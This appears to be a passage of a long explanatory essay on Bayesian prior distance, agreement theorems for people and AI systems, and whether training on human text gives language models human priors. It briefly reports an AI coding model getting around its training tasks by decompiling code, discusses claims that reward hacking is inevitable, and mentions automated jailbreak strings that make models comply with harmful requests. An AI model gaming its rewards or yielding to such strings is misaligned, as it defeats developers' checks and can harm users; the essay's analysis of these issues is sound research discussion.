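At the end of the conversation, the prior distance for the whole space of nine wells is 0. If the contaminated well had been 7, 8 or 9, the conversation would have led Ruth and Tom to the component {7, 8, 9}, where both consider the remaining possibilities equally likely. A prior that puts 1/3 on each of those wells and 0 on the other six is compatible with everything they would believe in any state, so it is a common prior. *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) proves that a space has a common prior whenever one of its components has one. The distance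 for the whole space can therefore be 0 even when the agents disagree in the component they are actually in.

One remedy is to require a common prior with full support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every belief an agent might turn out to have. Morris showed that such a prior exists in a finite space exactly when there is no "acceptable" bet, one from which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody, in some state, expects to gain. Ruth and Tom have an acceptable bet, since they can trade the £5 ticket if they end up in {1, 2, 3} and pay each other nothing otherwise. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) extended Morris's result to infinite spaces and found that a probability distribution, or even a set of them, can't always represent this kind of consistency there. They propose speaking of consistent beliefs instead of a common prior.

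The same distinction explains Hellman's claim that more information can never increase prior distance. When an agent's cell splits in two, every prior that was compatible with the agent's beliefs stays compatible, and others become compatible because the weights of the two parts can now vary. The sets of compatible priors grow, so the distance between them can't increase. For the nine wells as a whole, it falls from 0.089 to 0. But the claim is about the whole structure of what the agents might learn. A particular piece of news can still move two agents further apart, as it does with Ruth and Tom.

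Hellman also proves that with $m$ states and $c$ cells at the start, a common prior must exist after at most $(n-1)m - c + 1$ refinements, each of which splits at least one cell, however far apart the agents' priors were. For Ruth and Tom, the maximum is eight refinements. Hellman suggests that this might justify, in some models, starting the analysis after the agents have received enough signals to be treated as having a common prior. This justification seems weak, because the common prior may exist only in a component that the agents have already ruled out.

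### How small differences grow

Evidence can magnify a difference between priors because conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence. Let $t$ be the total variation distance between priors $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let both agents learn that an event $E$ has occurred. Call the agent who gave $E$ the higher probability agent 1. For any event $A$ inside $E$,

$$\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(E)} - \frac{p_2(A)}{p_2(E)} \;\le\; \frac{p_1(A) - p_2(A)}{p_1(E)} \;\le\; \frac{t}{p_1(E)}$$

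The first step replaces $p_2(E)$ with the larger $p_1(E)$, which makes the subtracted term smaller. The left-hand side is the gap between the two posteriors for $A$, and its largest value over all such events is the new total variation distance. (If agent 2 gives $A$ the higher posterior, agent 1 gives the rest of $E$ a posterior higher by the same amount.) So the distance after learning $E$ is at most the old distance divided by the larger of the two prior probabilities of $E$.

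For the wells, $t$ is 0.089, and Tom's prior probability for {1, 2, 3} was the larger one, at 0.4, so the new distance could have been as much as 0.22. It was 0.167.

Suppose next that Ruth and Tom both give a pump a 1% chance of failing this winter. Ruth is sure that any failure would be due to corrosion, and Tom is sure that it would be due to frost. Their priors are only 0.01 apart, and they agree perfectly on almost every question about the pump. If the pump then fails, Ruth becomes certain of corrosion and Tom of frost, so the distance between them rises to 1, the largest possible. This is exactly the distance the formula allows after an event of probability 0.01.

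Statisticians know this effect from studying how much the choice of prior matters. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a similar bound with 2 instead of 1 in the numerator. This bound covers evidence that excludes some states and evidence that only makes them less likely. Cvetković and Lie (2025) added lower bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*. They concluded that posteriors in general do become more sensitive to the prior as the evidence becomes less probable, whereas an upper bound alone shows only that they can.

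For a given pair of priors, the growth may not last. With the test strips, Ruth and the Tom with the lower prior start 15 percentage points apart. The gap grows to 37 points after one red strip, then falls to 14 after a second and 2 after a third. Each further red strip makes the whole series less probable, but it also favours contamination so strongly that the priors stop mattering. Sprungk cites the standard theorem that explains this. Under suitable assumptions, and with finitely many unknown quantities, enough data will lead to the truth from any prior that doesn't exclude it. Priors matter most when there is little evidence, as for wells 1, 2 and 3, or when an unusual event happens only once.

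Work on "Bayesian brittleness" has produced the most alarming results of this kind. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) shows that an arbitrarily small change to a model, measured in total variation, can generally move a posterior value almost anywhere in its range. The bound above does not help in such cases, because a very precise measurement has a tiny probability. In response to the objection that these worst-case priors depend on the data, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) argues that worst-case priors always do, so the objection would rule out this whole way of testing a statistical analysis. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the results are less worrying for a comparison between a person and a language model, because nobody chose either prior after seeing the data in order to make them disagree.

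### Other measures of distance

Priors can also be compared with measures other than total variation. The following table compares several measures on a milder version of the broken pump example, in which Ruth is 99% sure that a failure would be due to corrosion and Tom is 99% sure that it would be due to frost.

| Measure | Before the pump fails | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.0196 | 1.96 |
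| Total variation distance | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence (natural logarithms) | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Wasserstein distance, if the two causes are $d$ apart | $0.0098\,d$ | $0.98\,d$ |
| Largest odds ratio | 9,801 | 9,801 |

L1 and total variation differ by a factor of two and are easy to confuse when comparing published figures. Hellman notes that his choice of L1 is mathematically arbitrary, since similar theorems hold for other distances if one also changes how to measure the size of a bet. L1 is paired with a limit on the largest payoff, which makes it a natural choice for disagreement about events, where the "payoff" is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

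KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with Tom's probabilities when Ruth's are correct. It is not symmetric in general, and it is infinite if Tom gives zero probability to something Ruth thinks possible, however unlikely. Its advantage is that it is additive. The KL divergence between two priors over hypotheses and evidence equals the divergence between their predictions of the evidence plus the average divergence between the resulting posteriors. Evidence therefore can't increase the divergence on average, when the average is weighted by Ruth's probabilities for the evidence. But a small average can come entirely from severe disagreements in rare circumstances. For the pump, there is a 1% chance of a divergence of 4.5 and a 99% chance of none, which averages to the original 0.045.

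Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This works well for quantities such as dates. If Ruth is certain that a delivery will come on 3 March and Tom is certain that it will come on 4 March, their total variation distance is 1, and it would still be 1 if Tom were certain of a date in December. The Wasserstein distance is one day when Tom expects 4 March and about nine months when he expects December. Sprungk recommends it for this reason when two distributions barely overlap. But it requires a sensible distance between states, and there is no obvious one between corrosion and frost. A small Wasserstein distance also doesn't limit disagreement about events. Even when their distance is one day, Ruth is certain that the delivery will come by the end of 3 March and Tom is certain that it won't. Sprungk's stability result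 for Wasserstein distance therefore assumes that the evidence doesn't distinguish sharply between neighbouring states.

The last row of the table is the only one that doesn't change. Ruth's odds for corrosion over frost are 99 to 1 and Tom's are 1 to 99, a ratio of 9,801. If both read the evidence in the same way, it multiplies their odds by the same factor and leaves this ratio alone. So if the relative odds of any two states differ between the priors by a factor of at most $k$, then no shared evidence can ever take the two agents' probabilities for an event further apart than

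$$\frac{\sqrt{k}-1}{\sqrt{k}+1}$$

For the test strips, $k$ is 4.75 and the limit is 37 points, almost exactly the gap after the first red strip. For the nine wells, $k$ is 2 and the limit is 0.172, just above the final gap of 0.167. Such a guarantee would be desirable for unusual situations, but checking it requires knowing both agents' probabilities for the rarest states, which are the hardest to measure.

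### How common are common priors?

Assuming a common prior by default would be reasonable if a distance of exactly zero were typical. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) shows that, when the agents' information partitions are fixed and their posteriors vary, the answer depends on whether the partitions are "tight". In a single common-knowledge component, this means that splitting any agent's cell would break the component apart. If the partitions are tight, every possible set of posteriors has a common prior. If they aren't, the sets of posteriors that have one are "nowhere dense", so they are exceptional, and an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can destroy the common prior.

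In an example with four states and two agents, agent 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent 2's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. These partitions are tight. Suppose that agent 1 considers state 2 twice as likely as state 1, agent 2 considers states 2 and 3 equally likely, and agent 1 considers state 3 three times as likely as state 4. Following the chain from state to state gives weights of 3, 6, 6 and 2, and dividing them by 17 gives a common prior. Any other ratios would also give a common prior, because there is no second chain that could produce conflicting weights.

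If we merge agent 2's first two cells into {1, 2, 3}, agent 2 also has an opinion about how likely state 1 is relative to state 2. A common prior then requires this opinion to match agent 1's exactly. The more the agents' cells overlap, the more such matches a common prior needs.

Hellman and Samet found that in a connected space with $m$ states and $n$ agents, the partitions are tight exactly when they have $(n-1)m + 1$ cells in total, and otherwise they have fewer. Hellman's eight-state example would need nine cells and has five, so it has a common prior only because he built one in. After learning the field and the pump, Ruth and Tom have six cells and would need ten. In the models that economists use most, each agent has private information, and every combination of the agents' private information is a possible state. These models are never tight, apart from trivial cases.

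Two agents with no private information have one cell each, and they have a common prior only if their probabilities are identical. A person and a language model will almost never meet that standard, so finding that they lack an exact common prior would tell us very little. The prior distance is more informative, because a small change in the agents' beliefs changes it only slightly.

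## What differing priors cost when people and AI systems must agree

Hellman's theorem limits how far apart two agents' opinions can be once those opinions are common knowledge. It doesn't cover how long the agents would have to talk to reach that point, or what would bring them closer still. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) tries to work out how long agreement would take for groups of people and AI systems that have to agree on what the AI systems should do.

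### Objectives, agents and states

The group has $N$ agents, at least one of them human and at least one an AI system, and $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has its own set of $D$ possible states, and a function $f$ scores each state between 0 and 1. A state might describe a user's request and everything the AI system did in response. Each agent starts with a prior over the states and some private information. The agents take turns announcing a number, usually their current expectation of the score, and everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability above $1-\delta$. The symbol $\delta$ is a probability of failure, as in Aaronson's bound, and $\nu$ is the prior distance.

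Nayebi measures prior distance as Hellman does but doesn't divide by the number of agents, so for two agents, $\nu$ is twice Hellman's figure. If each agent has only one compatible prior, $\nu$ is the L1 distance between the two priors.

All the agents use the same $f$, so the model covers people and AI systems that have the same goals and differ only in their expectations. It doesn't cover, for example, a person who disagrees with an AI system about how much privacy matters.

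### What the bounds count

The most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, any method of communication needs on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The proof in Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives each agent a private number and makes the score proportional to their sum, so nobody can estimate the score well without hearing from the others. Two agents must exchange at least $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits, which is just over 2 when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. These agents have a common prior, so this is purely the cost of sharing evidence.

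The factor $N^2$ is doubtful. The proof multiplies the communication needed for one pair by the number of pairs, but the same message can serve many pairs. Suppose 99 agents send rounded versions of their numbers to a hundredth agent, who adds them up and sends everyone the rounded total. All of them can then agree to within 0.1 after about 2,000 bits, whereas the pairwise count would require more than 10,000. This makes no difference for one person and one AI system.

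A second lower bound does include the prior distance:

$$MN^2\big(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

Nayebi's $D\nu$ bound applies when each bit of a message can shift the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor, and when the agents first establish a common prior and then use it to reach agreement. It also assumes that the agents' partitions are connected and tight. This is puzzling because Hellman and Samet showed that beliefs on tight partitions always fit a common prior, so Hellman's distance would be zero from the start. Here $\nu$ can only mean the distance between the agents' historical priors, and the agents could skip the stage that takes $D\nu$ bits because their beliefs already fit a common prior. Nayebi also proves a bound for protocols that leave the agents' posteriors closer together than their priors were. That bound has $\nu$ in place of $D\nu$, and the $\nu$ term adds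 almost nothing to it.

In the other direction, Nayebi presents an algorithm that is supposed to reach agreement, whatever the agents' priors, after at most on the order of

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The bound stays the same if the agents can only say "high", "medium" or "low".

The following table gives values for one person, one AI system and one objective. The states are all the combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts, so $D$ is about a million. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.1. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

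| Bound | Applies to | $\nu=0.1$ | $\nu=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | Any protocol, in the worst case | 13 bits | 13 bits |
| Lower bound with $D\nu$ | Protocols that first establish a common prior, with limited shifts per bit | 419,000 bits | 4,200 bits |
| Upper bound | Nayebi's algorithm | 5.5 million messages | 5.5 million messages |

Each further yes-or-no fact doubles $D$, and real tasks involve far more than 20 such facts. Adding agents and objectives also raises the upper bound on the number of messages. With five agents and ten objectives, the second term of the bound is about 780 billion messages. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a short list of objectives.

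The upper bound doesn't contain $\nu$, so it is the same for agents who start 0.001 apart as for agents who start 1 apart. Agents can skip the search for a common prior, which accounts for the term $MN^2D$, only if their distance is exactly zero. Reducing $\nu$ from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the second lower bound a hundredfold. The theorem then no longer rules out faster agreement, but it doesn't give a method for reaching it.

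### Disagreement with nothing left to learn

The algorithm has two stages. The agents first exchange expectations, and their cells split as they learn more, until they have enough cells to guarantee a common prior by Hellman and Samet's count. They then condition on that prior and finish with a version of Aaronson's conversation. The first stage needs at most on the order of $ND$ splits for each objective. To convert splits into messages, Nayebi argues that while the agents disagree, some cell must split each time the messages have gone round the whole group, because if two agents disagree, one will be surprised by the other's announcement and learn from it.

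Ruth and Tom's second conversation is a counterexample. Once only wells 1 to 3 are left, Ruth says 1/3 and Tom says 1/2. Each knows in advance what the other will say, so no cell splits however long they go on. Across all nine possible bad wells, there are nine cells between them that they could end up in, and the guarantee requires 13. They also fail the agreement criterion when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, because they finish 1/6 apart whenever the bad well is 1, 2 or 3, and Ruth gives this a probability of 1/3 and Tom a higher one.

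The proofs in the appendix to Nayebi's earlier paper don't cover this case. The proof for the first stage counts the splits and takes the number of messages from the claim about surprise. A later proof, for agents with limited computing power, makes the same assumption more explicitly. It assumes that if two agents disagree, there is some message that the sender is at least twice as likely to produce as the receiver would be, and it treats this message as a surprise to the receiver. But a receiver can expect a message that they wouldn't send themselves. For example, Tom is certain that Ruth will announce 1/3 at this point, even though he would never announce it himself.

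Richer messages wouldn't help either, because by this point Ruth and Tom have the same information and nothing left to disclose. In Lipman's simpler case, the asset owner and buyer never had any private information, so nothing either could truthfully report about their evidence would change the other's view.

So the upper bound can't hold for all rational agents with different priors, and it needs an extra assumption. One is that new evidence keeps arriving until the cells are fine enough, but this is demanding. For two agents, one way to have enough cells is for one of them to know the true state exactly. Another is that the agents agree to replace their priors with a compromise. That may be reasonable, and Hanson's argument about the origins of priors offers one reason to consider it, but the decision to change one's prior does not follow from Bayes' rule. The lower bounds don't rely on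 the claim about surprise.

### Why a small distance helps but is hard to confirm

A small $\nu$ does have a benefit that these bounds miss. Suppose that two agents with priors $p_1$ and $p_2$ talk until further announcements change nothing. Let $P$ be a common-knowledge component in which they might finish, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their final expectations there. Then

$$p_1(P)\,(q_1-q_2)=\sum_{s\in P}\big(p_1(s)-p_2(s)\big)\big(f(s)-q_2\big)$$

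because $q_2$ is the average of $f$ over $P$ under $p_2$, so the terms with $p_2(s)$ add up to zero. The difference $f(s)-q_2$ is never larger than 1 in size. Adding up over all the components therefore shows that the final gap, averaged by agent 1's prior, is at most $\nu$. If $\nu$ is below $\varepsilon\delta$, the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ is below $\delta$, and the agents meet the criterion without ever finding a common prior.

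With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, this requires $\nu$ below 0.01. Ruth and Tom started at 0.178, and their average final gap under Ruth's prior is 0.056. An average gap can be small even when the disagreement is severe in rare circumstances, as with the broken pump, and such a difference is also hard to find.

Nayebi demonstrates this with a "needle in a haystack". One of the $D$ states is a rare event, the needle. An AI system gives it a probability of zero and a person gives it $\nu/2$. Both spread the rest of their probability evenly over the other states, which makes the L1 distance between them $\nu$. The function $f$ is 1 for the needle and 0 for everything else, and the tolerance is $\nu/8$. Now suppose that the person can't calculate their own expectation and has to estimate it by drawing $L$ states at random from their prior. The chance that they never draw the needle is at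 least $1-\nu L/2$. If that happens, their estimate is 0 and the correct value is $\nu/2$, an error of four times the tolerance. To bring the chance of this down to 1/4, they need at least

$$L=\frac{3}{2\nu}$$

draws. That is 150 for a $\nu$ of 0.01 and 1.5 million for a $\nu$ of one in a million. So the smaller the difference, the more samples it takes to find it. A researcher who compares a person and a model on 1,000 randomly drawn cases can't rely on the test to reveal a needle when $\nu$ is below about 0.0015.

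Nayebi infers from this result that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The inference goes further than the proof, which covers only agents who draw states at random. A person who already suspects that a particular state is the needle can ask the AI system how likely it is with one question. Nayebi also draws more convincing practical advice from the result, which is to concentrate oversight on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of sampling all states evenly.

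### Agents with limited computing power

The bounds on messages and bits assume that agents can apply Bayes' rule without any computational effort. Hanson introduced the term "Bayesian wannabes" for agents who can't do this but try to estimate what they would conclude if they could. According to Nayebi, Hanson showed that if two wannabes knowingly disagree about such an estimate, they must also knowingly disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world. Different information about the world therefore can't fully explain their disagreement.

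Nayebi extends Aaronson's procedure for such agents to many agents and objectives. Each agent can evaluate $f$ for a given state and can draw states from anyone's prior, but can't draw from a posterior, which would include only states that fit everything said so far. So each agent prepares a tree of draws before the conversation begins. The tree has one level for every message, with $B$ draws at the first level and $B$ more branching from each draw at the next. As the messages arrive, the agent gives more weight to the draws that fit them and takes a weighted average. A tree for $R$ messages has about $B^R$ entries. At a tolerance of 0.1, $B$ has to be at least 400, so even a ten-message conversation requires about $10^{26}$ draws.

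Starting with a common prior saves the agents only the part of this work spent finding one. They still need a tree for the rest of the conversation, because knowing someone's prior doesn't immediately tell you which evidence would have led them to say 40%. In Nayebi's example, two agents share a prior and have one objective, and the tolerance and the failure probability are both 1/2. The agents must also be hard to distinguish from true Bayesians, but only by a loose standard. The formula then gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits.

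This figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that agreement requires this much. It is so large because it assumes nothing about the posteriors. Nayebi points out that it can fall dramatically if the posteriors are easy to sample from. For example, if the states consist of independent yes-or-no facts, an agent who learns some of the facts can fix those and sample the rest as before. Real problems are rarely that simple, but they usually have some structure that people and AI systems could exploit.

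### Agreement through calibration

Another line of work assumes neither a common prior nor exact Bayesian calculation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor and a predictive model that make predictions about a new patient every day. The model was trained on far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns giving a probability for some outcome until their probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then both receive the actual outcome.

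Collina and colleagues define "conversation calibration", a condition stronger than ordinary calibration that also takes into account what the other party has just said. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, then half of the patients had the outcome on the days when the model said 30% and the doctor replied 50%. The same must be true for every pair of numbers in every round, and for the model's replies to the doctor.

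On those days, the model's average squared error is 0.29 and the doctor's is 0.25, an improvement of 0.04, which is the square of the gap between them. Whenever the parties are still more than $\varepsilon$ apart, the latest reply must have reduced the average squared error in this way. Squared error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue for long. This is Aaronson's argument with the actual frequency of outcomes in place of the common prior. After enough days, the doctor and the model agree within $2/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, which is 2,000 rounds when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

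Ruth and Tom could not stay deadlocked under this condition. Suppose they have the same conversation about many estates, with Ruth always saying 1/3 and Tom always saying 1/2. The school's water can't be contaminated both a third and a half of the time, so at least one of them is miscalibrated, and the test results will eventually show who.

The condition therefore concerns how well each party's beliefs fit the facts more than how well they fit the other party's beliefs. Collina and colleagues prove that a Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation-calibrated no matter how the other party behaves. A Bayesian with an incorrect prior may not be. By Aumann's theorem, two Bayesians who share an incorrect prior will still agree, but they may both be wrong.

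The main drawback is that the method needs a long record of similar cases with known outcomes. The guarantee for converting an ordinary model requires on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ days, which is a billion when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.1 and about 50,000 when they are 0.3. The method can't help with questions that arise only once or whose answers nobody ever learns, and these are often the questions where priors matter most.

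In a variant that requires less of the doctor, the parties exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities. They agree when each considers the other's recommendation within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Agreement takes about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, or 100 in the example, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. Each party's predictions must be right on average for every pair of recommendations. A successor paper, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), uses agreement to combine the parties' information. It too makes no assumption about how the cases arise, and Bayesian reasoners also satisfy its conditions.

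Developers can make a predictive model meet the condition. Collina and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that keeps the model's first answer and uses past outcomes to adjust its later replies, making it approximately conversation-calibrated with anyone. An ordinary AI assistant has no such correction. Even if its first answers are well calibrated, it will fail the condition if it moves towards users' opinions more than their accuracy justifies. Collina and colleagues suggest that their framework might help explain why language models reach a consensus when they debate a question, but their theorems are about numerical predictions, not debates in ordinary language.

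For people, conversation calibration is an assumption. Collina and colleagues argue that it is more likely to hold than perfect rationality because it is weaker, but their work is theoretical and they did not test it on doctors or anyone else. Cowen and Hanson report that people can predict whether the other person's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own, which is hard to reconcile with both people being conversation-calibrated. This suggests that in many ordinary disagreements at least one person is not.

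## The argument that human training data gives human priors

None of the theorems so far gives a reason to expect that people and AI systems start close together. The usual reason is that language models learn from people's writing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Language models learn from what people wrote.
2. A model that predicts this text well must match the distribution it came from.
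3. That distribution carries people's beliefs about the world.
4. So the model's prior is close to a human one, and the model and a person will disagree little.

Most people who argue about this care more about an AI system's motives than about the probabilities it assigns, and some of their points are relevant to only one of these.

### Defenders and critics

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that training on human data doesn't make a mind human-like. A system can model people well without being like a person, he says, just as it can model clouds well without being a cloud. He expects that most systems able to imitate people extremely well would be complex and alien. He thinks human plans are human because of a lot of complicated machinery in the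 brain, which training on text isn't guaranteed to reproduce.

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope takes the opposite view. His *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* responds to the claim that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Pope expects AI systems to occupy a small corner too, partly because machine learning resembles human learning and partly because the systems learn mostly from human-written text. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, he added that one can describe any training process as random sampling from some prior, so Bensinger needs to say which prior he means and how it differs from a human learner's. People's inductive biases also differ from one another, and Pope thinks that human data gives networks somewhat human-like ones. He guessed that the evidence slightly or moderately favors his side, with murky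 implications for safety.

Another participant objected that similar data and a similar training goal can't be enough, because an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would have both and nobody would expect it to think like a person. That seems right about thinking, but prior distance compares only probabilities, not how a system arrives at them. A weather model works very differently from a meteorologist, yet the two may give the same chance of rain. Bensinger's cloud comparison is therefore a weaker objection to the claim about beliefs than to the claim about motives. How a system works still matters in unusual situations, where two systems that have always given the same answers may give different ones.

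*Nature < Nurture for AIs* also argues that training matters more than architecture, while conceding that even large base models are "pretty alien". Its main reason is that few kinds of mind work well, so very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts as they become competent, just as accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same detectors for curves. By this reasoning, even octopuses that had built a civilisation capable of inventing language models would have reasonably human values. If so, people and models agree partly because they are learning about the same world. This convergence should be strongest on questions where feedback from the world corrects mistakes, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data.

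The fullest recent defence is *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate the many characters, or personas, that appear in text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from the internal activity of networks. Lu and colleagues found a direction in this activity that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. The same direction already exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

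Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system with no goals of its own, and all goal-directed behavior comes from the character it runs. At the other extreme, the network is an alien agent, called a "shoggoth" after a fictional monster, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* points out that whatever in the network classifies something as a sandwich probably does the same job as its counterpart in a human brain. Where the match is poor, as with "virtuous", people don't match each other either. A person and a model need shared concepts to have comparable beliefs. But Ruth and Tom both know what "contaminated" means, and they still assigned it different probabilities.

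### How much of the training is still human text

Developers now train models on a great deal of text that other models wrote. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If all of it was included, it would make up about two-fifths of the 20-trillion-token mix from which Arcee drew its training data. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are rephrased web documents. For example, a model might turn an article into questions and answers or give it a more instructive tone.

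*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model it pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, describes a similar mixture. The largest part, a combination of filtered web pages and synthetic web text, makes up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second. Nvidia also added machine-written questions about facts from Wikipedia, and moral scenarios with situations and norms taken from existing datasets. Qwen3, a Chinese model, wrote the reasoning that leads to the answer in each scenario.

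*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, rather than directly on human text. The models got the best scores for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with a small fraction of the usual number of tokens. When asked about people and things outside those articles, one of the models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Readiness to admit ignorance is part of how an agent handles uncertainty, and here it seems to have depended heavily on how the developers designed the data.

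Defenders can reply that rephrased documents still make the claims that people made, which is mostly true, but a prior also depends on how often each claim appears. Suppose that 10% of documents about a water test describe it as unreliable, and that they come from careful sources the curators like. If the curators expand each of those documents into five rephrased versions and leave the rest alone, the share describing the test as unreliable rises to 36%. The model may end up closer to the experts and further from the average person.

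The other change is the growth of reinforcement learning. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain write that reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, are central to how leading companies train their models. They cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announces a coding model whose post-training used more computing power than the pretraining of its base model.

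Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that this later model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again so that the program passes its tests. The reward depends on the tests, so the model has no human solution to imitate. The model sometimes found a way around the task, in one case by decompiling other code to recover what it was supposed to work out.

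It isn't clear how far this trend will go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from fitted scaling laws and finds that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of computing power as the total grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls.

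Computing power is a poor measure of how much training changes a model's beliefs. For example, rewards for passing software tests contain little information about wells or elections. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning builds on what the base model knows. This supports the argument that human training data gives models human priors, although a model could keep its knowledge and still change its probabilities.

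Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches models anything new. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make assistants less like their base models. Their impression was that this did not happen in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure it.

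Two of their examples show that some base-model behavior can survive post-training and some can change. In the first, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. It continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. In the second, the text describes a coin flip that will decide between two tasks, and it stops just before the result. Heads means a dice problem of a kind that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails means a plan to poison a city's water. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave substantially more probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%, so post-training had made the prediction depend on what the Assistant would like to happen.

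### What a low loss guarantees

The second premise has a proof behind it. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that text in context $c$ continues with token $x$, and let $q(x \mid c)$ be the model's probability for that token. The model's average log loss in that context is

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log q(x \mid c) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log p(x \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

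The two logarithms of $p$ on the right cancel, leaving the left-hand side. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence. The KL divergence reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the text's exactly.

Suppose that 20% of writers continue a certain sentence with "contaminated" and 80% with "clean", and that a model assigns these words probabilities of 30% and 70%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.500 and the loss is 0.526. The difference of 0.026 is the KL divergence, which is the extra loss caused by the model's error.

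A small divergence also limits the typical gap between probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token over all contexts, the total variation distance averages at most about 0.07. So a model that predicts text nearly perfectly can't be far from the distribution of text in most contexts that occur in human writing.

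This guarantee is hard to use because nobody knows the exact entropy of human text. A loss of 2 might be 1.99 entropy and 0.01 divergence, or 1.5 and 0.5. When two models predict the same text, the entropy cancels and the difference in loss equals the difference in divergence, but that shows only which model is closer to the distribution of human text, not how close either one is.

A second, more serious difficulty is that the overall loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so the average can be small even when the divergence in rare contexts is large, as with the broken pump. With an average of 0.01, the divergence could be as high as 10 throughout the rarest thousandth of the text. The loss does not limit the divergence in contexts that never occur. Many questions people might want an AI system's opinion on are new, so they belong to these poorly constrained contexts.

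Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Hardly anyone writes such strings, so a model's training text contains almost no examples of how to respond to them. Models also make mistakes in ordinary language unlike those people make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 despite being generally good at mathematics.

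Marks and colleagues explain such failures as limits of the underlying network. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write scientists who get it wrong, even if they are meant to be competent. In the same way, the network may be portraying a competent Assistant badly. This explanation defends their theory, but it doesn't support the argument about disagreement, because a person who asks which number is larger gets the wrong answer either way.

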